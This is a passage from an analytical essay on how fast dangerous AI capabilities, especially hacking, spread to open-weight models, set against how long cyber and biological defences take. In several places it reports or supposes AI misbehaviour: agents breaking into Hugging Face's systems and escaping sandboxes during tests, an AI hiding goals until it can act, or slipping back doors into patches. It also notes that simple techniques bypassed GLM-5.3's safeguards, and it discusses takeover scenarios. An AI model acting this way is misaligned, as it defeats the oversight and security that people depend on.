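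The tests would also have to be new to the models. An independent team could write fresh ones for each generation, keep them out of training data and run older models on them for comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes further precautions for measuring misalignment that spreads from narrow harmful training to unrelated behaviour. Researchers would compare each model with a similar one trained on harmless data, test it outside the subject of its training, and measure any loss of ability separately, so that they don't mistake incompetence for misalignment. The paper also shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways, so misbehaviour could get worse without changing that rate.

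The hardest requirement is that the measure predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Before each release, a developer could publish how often it expects several kinds of serious failure, then compare those predictions with what its monitoring finds after release. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5 would have failed this check. If the predictions were accurate for several increasingly capable models in a row, forecasters would have some reason to extend the trend. However, a model that hid its goals until it could achieve them might pass every time.

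Companies now release models often enough to collect five or six such results in perhaps 18 months. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, probably before anyone would have that many results.

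## How quickly dangerous capabilities spread to other developers

A developer can't protect the world from a careless competitor's equally capable models just by aligning its own. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the diffusion lag (the time before many other developers catch up) ranged from two months to a year, depending on the capability and on who counts as having it.

### Two effects of cheaper training

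Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computing power. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets a better model for the same money. In their illustration, the developer with the largest computing budget is the first to reach a "Capability X". As training gets cheaper, a developer with a moderate budget can reach X, and then one with a small budget, but by then the two with larger budgets can train much better models.

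For example, suppose X costs $1 billion to train in 2027 and the cost falls to a quarter each year. A developer with a smaller, constant budget has to wait:

lag in years = log(first cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly factor)

With $100 million, that is log 10 ÷ log 4 years, or about 20 months, and with $10 million it is about 40 months. For each budget, the last three columns of the table show what the model it buys would have cost in 2027.

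| Year | Cost of X | $1 billion buys | $100 million buys | $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| 2028 | $250 million | $4 billion | $400 million | $40 million |
| 2029 | $63 million | $16 billion | $1.6 billion | $160 million |
| 2030 | $16 million | $64 billion | $6.4 billion | $640 million |
| 2031 | $4 million | $256 billion | $26 billion | $2.6 billion |

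The largest developer always has ten times the resources of the second. If it also doubles its spending every year, its advantage is more than thirtyfold by the time the second developer can afford capability X. But X remains just as dangerous when another developer has a better model. If X is the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen, it is as useful to that amateur in 2031 as it would have been in 2027.

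How fast costs fall matters more than the initial cost. If X initially cost $2 billion, the smallest developer would wait only six months longer. If costs halved each year instead of falling to a quarter, its wait would double to more than six and a half years.

All this assumes that each developer trains its own model. Once one developer publishes the weights of a model with X, everyone else only has to pay to run it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The lag therefore depends mostly on when the best-funded developer willing to publish its weights reaches X.

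### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Researchers measure how long capabilities take to spread by matching an open-weight model with an earlier closed one, but they choose the match differently. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

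The test is generous to open models. To account for uncertainty in the index, Epoch AI recalculated it many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher gives an average lag of six months. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 had found a lag of three months.

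Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was between two and six months for several leading open models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

An open model's lag is shortest when measured on release day, because it then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. If a new open model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind on release, the lag would rise from 64 to 154 days before each new release and average 109. This could explain much of the difference between Raschka's lower figures and Epoch AI's four months.

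Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete, and found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which puts open models 4.4 months behind. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same difference would be a lag of 2.9 months. As progress speeds up, the lag can therefore shrink even if the difference in ability doesn't.

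The largest open models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has. Most users would have to rent a server, and the company renting it out might notice an attack and cut them off, which nobody could do if the model ran on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year. A policy that relies on cloud companies to watch their customers could therefore work for about a year after each new ability appears, compared with several months for one that relies on keeping the weights secret.

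The lag also depends on decisions by a few companies. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Chinese and was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights, the lag could have been almost twice as long.

### Why the lag in a dangerous ability may differ

None of the general measurements measures danger. A model can write essays and software nearly as well as the leading models and still be much worse at breaking into computers. K3, for example, was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July 2026. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*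 (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious result of an attack, which is running code of the attacker's choosing. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

Most measurements show open models lagging further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking was shrinking, but Barry's later figure makes it unclear whether that has continued.

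Developers' training choices can also make the general lag look too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Somebody planning an attack needs a model that can handle problems it wasn't trained on, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

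All these comparisons start from the date a closed model became public, but the gap starts when somebody could first build one. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. The delay can be considerable for the most dangerous abilities, since companies hesitate to release those. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders.

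There are other reasons to think the lag in danger is shorter. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Users who have the weights can also add better tools or train the models further on attacks.

An attacker may also not need a model as good as the leaders. K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven, and the assessment ranks K3 well below them. But an attacker with a 10% chance per attempt would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The true chance would be lower, because real networks have defenders who might notice the first failure, and the simulation had none. Still, a model can be several months behind on average scores and already give attackers the same ability in a less reliable form.

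The best evidence on a specific dangerous ability comes from GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it shares Mythos Preview's strength at building complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer and gains if customers distrust open models. But the five-month gap they report is within AISI's range and shorter than Barry's, so they don't seem to have overstated or understated how quickly the ability spread.

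| Source | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter test |
| Raschka, 2024 to 2026 | General, on the day of release | 2 to 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private benchmarks | 4 to 6 and 8 to 10 months |
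| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September 2026 | Building complete cyberattacks | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General, on a consumer graphics card | Up to a year |

No comparable series seems to exist for biology. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, so the lag could be quite different for AI that helps make a weapon.

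### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can try to delay the spread of one ability while still publishing a model's weights. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that this extra training also made the model steadily better at hacking. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning.

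Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. In its test, a model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

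| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still solves well over twice as many as K3, which Moonshot had announced 99 days earlier. The unfiltered version scored 57 points higher than K3, and at that rate of progress the 9.5 points lost to the removal amount to a delay of about two weeks. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, and comparing the odds of solving a task, which allows for this, gives a delay of about four weeks.

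It may have gained even less in practice, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than the released version, and an attacker could use that instead. Users could also train K3.1 Pro themselves on security material, much of which is public, although few have the computing power to retrain so large a model. One developer's restraint does little to extend the lag if another publishes a comparable model without similar restraint.

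Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to match its overall ability, had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September. The lag was longer for hacking. Maier reports Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so a closed model had passed its hacking level by about 24 July, at least 103 days before the weights were published. The longer lag may be due partly to the removal and partly to Chinese open models already being further behind in hacking than in general ability.

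### The adaptation buffer

The diffusion lag gives society some time to prepare, which AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues against trying to keep misusable AI out of people's hands indefinitely, comparing this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

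She therefore distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems of the day from policies aimed at a fixed ability. Tracking large clusters of chips can work for the most advanced systems, since they keep needing more chips, but it stops working for a fixed ability once a laptop is enough. Alexander expects Plan A's chip inspections to face the same problem eventually. Helping a novice engineer smallpox is a fixed ability, so in her view governments can only delay its spread and use the delay well.

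The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar objection based on how much effort nonproliferation takes. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those limits were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI models have no comparable bottleneck once their weights are public.

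Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available, so its length is any warning time before the ability exists plus the diffusion lag afterwards. For AI that builds complete cyberattacks, the lag was the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If defenders had accepted a reliable forecast seven months before Mythos Preview, the buffer would have lasted a year. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

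The end date is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as wide availability. For hacking, a reasonable end date is the release of an open-weight model that runs on a rented server. For an ability that cloud companies could detect and block, the end date might be as much as a year after the first system, when a model with that ability can run on a home computer. Analysts can project either date from past lags, but a sudden improvement in how people use existing models could end a buffer early. Toner's example is a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

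Developers can lengthen the buffer by waiting longer before publishing weights, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Six months of extra warning adds as much to the buffer as six months of delay, and it doesn't require anyone to hold back a product. But it is probably worth less, because defenders may ignore a forecast that they would take seriously once they had seen the ability demonstrated.

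Toner doesn't expect the buffer to be enough if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years of each other. She also limits the argument to misuse. The argument assumes that the danger spreads from a few responsible companies to many other people, but a misaligned AI could be dangerous to the first company that builds it.

### If adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a far slower process, in which AI takes decades to transform the economy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting people to adopt them. New methods can arrive every few months, but organisations have to change their habits, staff and rules before they benefit. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out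 around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine.

This could be right even though the lags above are correct. The lags measure when other people can get a model of a given ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe when most organisations will rely on such models for important work. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available worldwide on 4 November, but a hospital could still take ten years to use something like it for diagnosis.

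For misuse, the spread of models matters much more. A hospital can't adopt AI until its doctors, lawyers and regulators accept it, but a criminal group needs nobody's approval. If a million people download a model, even one with the skill and the wish to cause a disaster with it is too many. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to some of the obstacles an attacker faces. Besides instructions, making a pathogen takes laboratory work and materials, which a model can't supply. This limits how many people with a dangerous model can use it to cause a disaster, but it doesn't mean that the few who can will take decades.

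An AI with no access to money, computers or other people's systems has few ways to take over, so researchers have longer to find alignment methods if companies and governments grant that access slowly. AI companies are an exception, since they use their newest models in their own research almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't reliably keep an AI out. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, though Hugging Face hadn't given them access.

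Slow adoption also delays protection. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they download it, while a defence works only after thousands of hospitals, power companies and software suppliers have adopted it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations like these change, the economic effects of AI will be gradual, but the gap between attackers gaining a dangerous ability and defences being in place could be much longer than the few months the ability takes to spread.

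## How long defences take: evidence from cybersecurity and biosecurity

Society could also close the gap without solving alignment, by making attacks fail. If companies fix the software flaws that AI could exploit, and health services can stop an engineered disease before it spreads far, a misaligned AI or a terrorist with an open-weight model may attempt a catastrophe but do little harm.

This approach suits threats that people already understand, such as hacking and epidemics. It is less convincing against superintelligence, which could find a kind of attack that nobody had prepared for, or help run the defences for years before switching them off. Vitalik Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of defence, thinks attackers can have the advantage in one field without winning overall, because strong defences elsewhere can compensate. For example, an AI that could break into any computer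 would still need people or robots to act for it in the physical world. But a superintelligence might have the advantage in every field.

### The head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an alternative plan in which about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, which Yudkowsky cited as an example of unusually careful engineering, for 27 years. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI would probably advance substantially within a few months.

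Others also expected the head start to be short. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave defenders "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

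GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues compared with Mythos Preview, came out in August, so Stamos was about a month too optimistic. Anthropic's forecast could still come true, because it referred to "many" companies and GLM-5.3 comes from only one. But attackers need only one company to publish its model's weights.

Past trends suggested a longer wait. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so closed models on the trend would have matched it around November, and open-weight models later. The next head start was similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Kimi model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June.

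Most defenders got much less than five months. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, less than three months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools. It opened a wider programme for vetted security teams in October, when attackers could already download GLM-5.3.

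The safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the basic level of defensive access. Teams with permission to simulate attacks weren't blocked on any and completed 34. Much defensive work doesn't involve tasks like these, but a defender who wants to simulate an attack on a network may find the unguarded open model more useful.

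### From finding a flaw to repairing it

Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than people could repair them. A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and told their maintainers about 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had repaired 75 of them.

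A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Before that, somebody had to reproduce it, judge its severity and write a report. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. According to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches.

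Those numbers came early, since developers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw in their software. But later figures look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public list contained 37,966 findings and 217 fixes on 2 November. Almost 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes had been added in the previous eight weeks.

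At the average rate since April, about 31 fixes a month, clearing the list would take a century. That is a poor forecast, because the list probably misses many repairs and some findings aren't worth repairing. VulnCheck, a security company critical of Anthropic's claims, has counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic discovered. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six others as minor. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a prominent security expert, calls the data "fishy" and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. Even so, none of the published counts suggests that open-source maintainers repaired most of their flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived.

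Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, and Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. AI can both find flaws and write patches, but people still have to check the patches. The security company Veracode found that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a risky flaw, according to The Hacker News.

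A patch protects users only once they install it. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to deal with flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days the year before, according to Verizon figures republished by Blizine (2026). They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws and did nothing about 16%. Some devices never receive updates, because the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting them. A hospital may also keep an old computer because a scanner won't work without it. Owners have to isolate or replace such systems, and AI that is better at writing patches won't make that much faster.

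### Attackers can read the patches too

Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the published fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this information before the fix reached users. They gave the model the changes Mozilla had published for upcoming versions of Firefox and up to 48 hours to attack the current version.

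It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Anyone who visited the model's web page with one of those versions would have let it read files on their computer, without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, the fastest took 12 hours, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

The set-up cost more, as Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla didn't know about at the time and has since repaired. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. The experiment shows that a patient amateur with some money could attack one major browser, though perhaps not every browser.

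Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If Mozilla published a fix at the start of the week and an attacker needed two days to exploit it, users would be exposed for five days. Daily updates would remove most of that exposure but leave developers less time to check that an update didn't break anything.

Real attackers were already fast before these models existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that attackers began using a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch in 2018, and one day before it in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates an average of seven days before the patch for the latest year. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers used. But they show that faster patching alone can't stop the worst attacks, since many start when no patch exists.

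Two cases from autumn 2026 fit this pattern. Attackers exploited a critical flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store code, one day after the flaw became public (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). In October, somebody leaked two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, before its developers had fixes ready, according to *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026).

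### How much damage attackers have done

If Mythos-level hacking were enough to cause a catastrophe, one might have been expected by December. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected attacks to increase, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. When he first wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm.

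A rush of critical flaws followed, including ones in PHP and GitLab, and some people called it "Black October". Companies that respond to attacks struggled to keep up, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert largely stands by his view but writes that he is nervous about it. He also points out that a browser flaw is only one part of an attack, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit the page.

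VulnCheck reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is another reason for calm, though a weaker one than it appears, because defenders knew about those flaws first. An attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.3 can search for different flaws, which would not be credited to Anthropic and so would not appear in this count.

Defences have so far kept the damage well below catastrophe, though they are far from complete. Either Mythos-level hacking isn't a dangerous capability in the sense used here, or it is one and society has been lucky for a few months. That is too little time to tell which is true, and the answer affects when the cybersecurity gap started.

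### What forecasters expect from AI-enabled epidemics

Biology has no comparable record, so the best evidence comes from forecasts. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000, deliberately or by accident.

| Situation | Median expert's yearly risk |
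|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on models | 0.4% |

By these estimates, AI assistance makes such an epidemic five times as likely, and the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That would make defence close to adequate without any new science. But the experts were guessing about events with almost no precedent, and the safeguards they considered include keeping models proprietary. Once a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, users can remove its safeguards, leaving only the screening.

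The study also shows how quickly warning time can disappear. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then tested existing models with the non-profit SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them in April 2025. The test measured advice on laboratory problems, which is only part of making a weapon, so the result doesn't mean the risk had already risen to 1.5%.

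An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be far smaller than COVID-19. Many writers on the gap worry about much larger disasters, for which these percentages would presumably be lower.

### Vaccines in 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for its first authorisation 100 days after scientists recognise a new threat. The G7 countries backed this goal in 2021. The first COVID-19 vaccine to complete full trials took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, by far the fastest development of a vaccine for a new disease. A year after that authorisation, little more than half of the world's population had received a dose.

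A 2021 White House plan set targets for that second step: enough vaccine for the United States within 130 days and for the world within 200. Building the capacity to meet those targets would cost about $65 billion and take seven to ten years. If AI that can help make a pathogen arrives before that capacity is in place, a government's response to an outbreak would take closer to the 326 days.

Even 100 days can be too long to wait for a vaccine. If scientists recognise a disease when 100 people have it, and cases double every five days, about 105 million people will have had it 100 days later. If masks and clean air lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, the total is 3,200. The vaccine goal relies on other defences to slow the disease, and an attacker who released the pathogen in many cities at once would make that harder.

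### Masks, clean air and DNA screening

Good masks work against any airborne disease, including one that nobody has seen before, but manufacturers can't make enough of them after an outbreak starts. In early 2020 the American manufacturer 3M took about two months to double its production of respirators to 1.1 billion a year, or one for every seven people in the world. It expected to need up to another year to double production again. Reusable rubber respirators last much longer, so governments could buy them in advance for the workers who keep food, water and power going. How long it takes to equip those workers depends mostly on when a government places the order.

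Air disinfection is slower because it means equipping buildings. Filters are available now. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light can kill airborne germs in occupied rooms, apparently with little risk to skin and eyes, but they are still expensive and uncommon. There seems to be no published estimate of when enough buildings could have them. As a rough comparison, the share of American households using LED bulbs for most of their indoor lighting rose from 4% in 2015 to 47% in 2020. Without a government programme, far-ultraviolet lamps would probably take longer to spread because, unlike LEDs, they don't save their owners money or fit existing sockets.

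The main obstacle to screening DNA orders is legal. A supplier's computer can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences in minutes. American rules published in 2024 required federally funded scientists, from 2025, to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace the rules, but they missed the deadline. Neither version of the policy would stop a privately funded buyer from ordering from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen. Estimates that count only the technical work may therefore be too short, since even this cheap and fairly uncontroversial measure has been in dispute for two years.

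### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin published a reply in July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* to add comments. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously better at attacking while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. Yet in the same scenario, AI brings dramatic advances in medicine before 2030. He argues that a world that can cure most diseases should also be able to stop a new one from spreading.

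He roughly estimates that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3 because infected people would stay at home, and even a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, at which point an outbreak stops growing.

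The calculation depends on nearly everyone having the protections. If half of all transmission happened where people lacked them, a measles patient who would have infected 18 others would still infect nine or ten. But Buterin doesn't need his numbers to be exact. He argues that the scenario treats extinction as the natural result of a misaligned superintelligence without considering what defenders would do with years of advanced technology.

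He is also optimistic about computer security in the long run, since developers can use AI to find flaws before they release a program. Anthropic mostly agrees, though neither gives a date for the improvement. Anthropic describes the present as an interim period in which people discover flaws quickly and repair them slowly.

### Replies to Buterin

One reply to Buterin is that physical defences take time to build, however clever the design. In *AI 2027*, less than three years pass between Agent-4 and the attack, whereas LED bulbs took five years to reach half of American homes. Buterin can answer that the scenario also has robots building factories quickly, and that some of those factories could make air filters. That answer works if somebody decides early enough to make them, but people who believe their AI is aligned may see no need to equip every building against a plague.

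A second reply is that an attacker needs only one success. If defences stop 99% of attempts and attackers make 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. This is a serious problem when thousands of people have the same model. It is less serious for a single misaligned AI, because a failed attempt would reveal its intentions and people might shut it down. Adding layers of defence also lowers the odds of success. An attack with a 30% chance of getting past each of five independent layers succeeds about once in 400 tries.

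The strongest reply to Buterin is that the defenders may be relying on the attacker. By 2030 in the story, the AIs that would design the vaccines, monitor the sensors and run the security systems are planning the attack. Making them more capable would then improve the attack, and they would still control the defence.

Real defenders already face a mild version of this problem. They rely on models whose alignment nobody can guarantee, including relatives of the one that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest Mythos model is better at finding flaws and less likely to leave its closed test environment. That is progress, but even a small failure rate matters when there are so many flaws to patch. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 in four months. If an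 AI wrote a patch for each one and hid a back door in one of every 10,000 patches, the partners would install about 13 back doors.

People could catch many of these by reviewing each patch, but human review is already the slowest part of the process. Dropping it would speed up the defence but remove the main check on the AI. Defenders could use a less capable model that they trust more, or have models from different companies check each other's work. Both would help, unless the models shared the same flaw or cooperated. A defence that depends on AI therefore has to wait, to some extent, for progress in alignment.

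In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin describes a condition under which defence fails. He says that if every AI improves exponentially, the balance of power between them stays the same, but if progress accelerates, a small lead grows. For example, an attacker six months ahead is twice as capable as the defender if ability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. His worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets the first AI to find it make all the later discoveries before anyone else. His optimism about defence depends on a fairly gradual takeoff, which looks less likely under the takeoff forecasts of November 2026 than it did when he wrote his reply.

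### Defence times beside diffusion lags

To keep up with misuse, defenders have to finish a defence before many attackers gain the dangerous ability. Published figures allow a comparison of these two times only for cybersecurity. A dash means there seems to be no usable estimate.

| Threat | Defence | Time to adequate defence | Diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on web browsers | Weekly updates | Days to weeks for each flaw | 4 to 7 months |
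| Attacks on companies and public services | Patching | About two months for each flaw, if they fix it at all | 4 to 7 months |
| Attacks on the world's critical software | All of the above | "Might take years" (Anthropic) | 4 to 7 months |
| Attacks on devices that get no updates | Isolation or replacement | – | 4 to 7 months |
| Engineered epidemic | Vaccines | 100 to 200 days after detection, following 7 to 10 years of preparation | – |
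| Engineered epidemic | Stockpiled respirators | – | – |
| Engineered epidemic | Air disinfection | – | – |
| Engineered epidemic | Universal DNA screening | – | – |
| Mass manipulation by AI | – | – | – |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | – | – | – |

The two-month figure for companies and public services adds the average time to write a patch (two weeks) to the median time to deal with a flaw (43 days). The sum is rough because the two figures come from different sets of flaws.

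Two months is shorter than the lag, so defenders can repair a flaw in time if they start as soon as a leading model finds it. But the next model finds more. Mozilla discovered over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Defenders will catch up only when a new model searches well-maintained software and finds fewer serious flaws than the last one did. Firefox would be a good place to look for that change, because Mozilla repairs flaws quickly and publishes the numbers.

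## How cumulative risk depends on the length of the gap

How much worse a ten-year gap is than a six-month one depends on how many actors hold dangerous AI, how dangerous each is, and whether they would all fail for the same reason. A simple formula shows how much each factor matters.

### The basic formula

Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per actor-year given that none has happened yet. Let N be the number of actors and W the length of the gap in years. Suppose for now that λ and N stay constant and that the actors fail independently.

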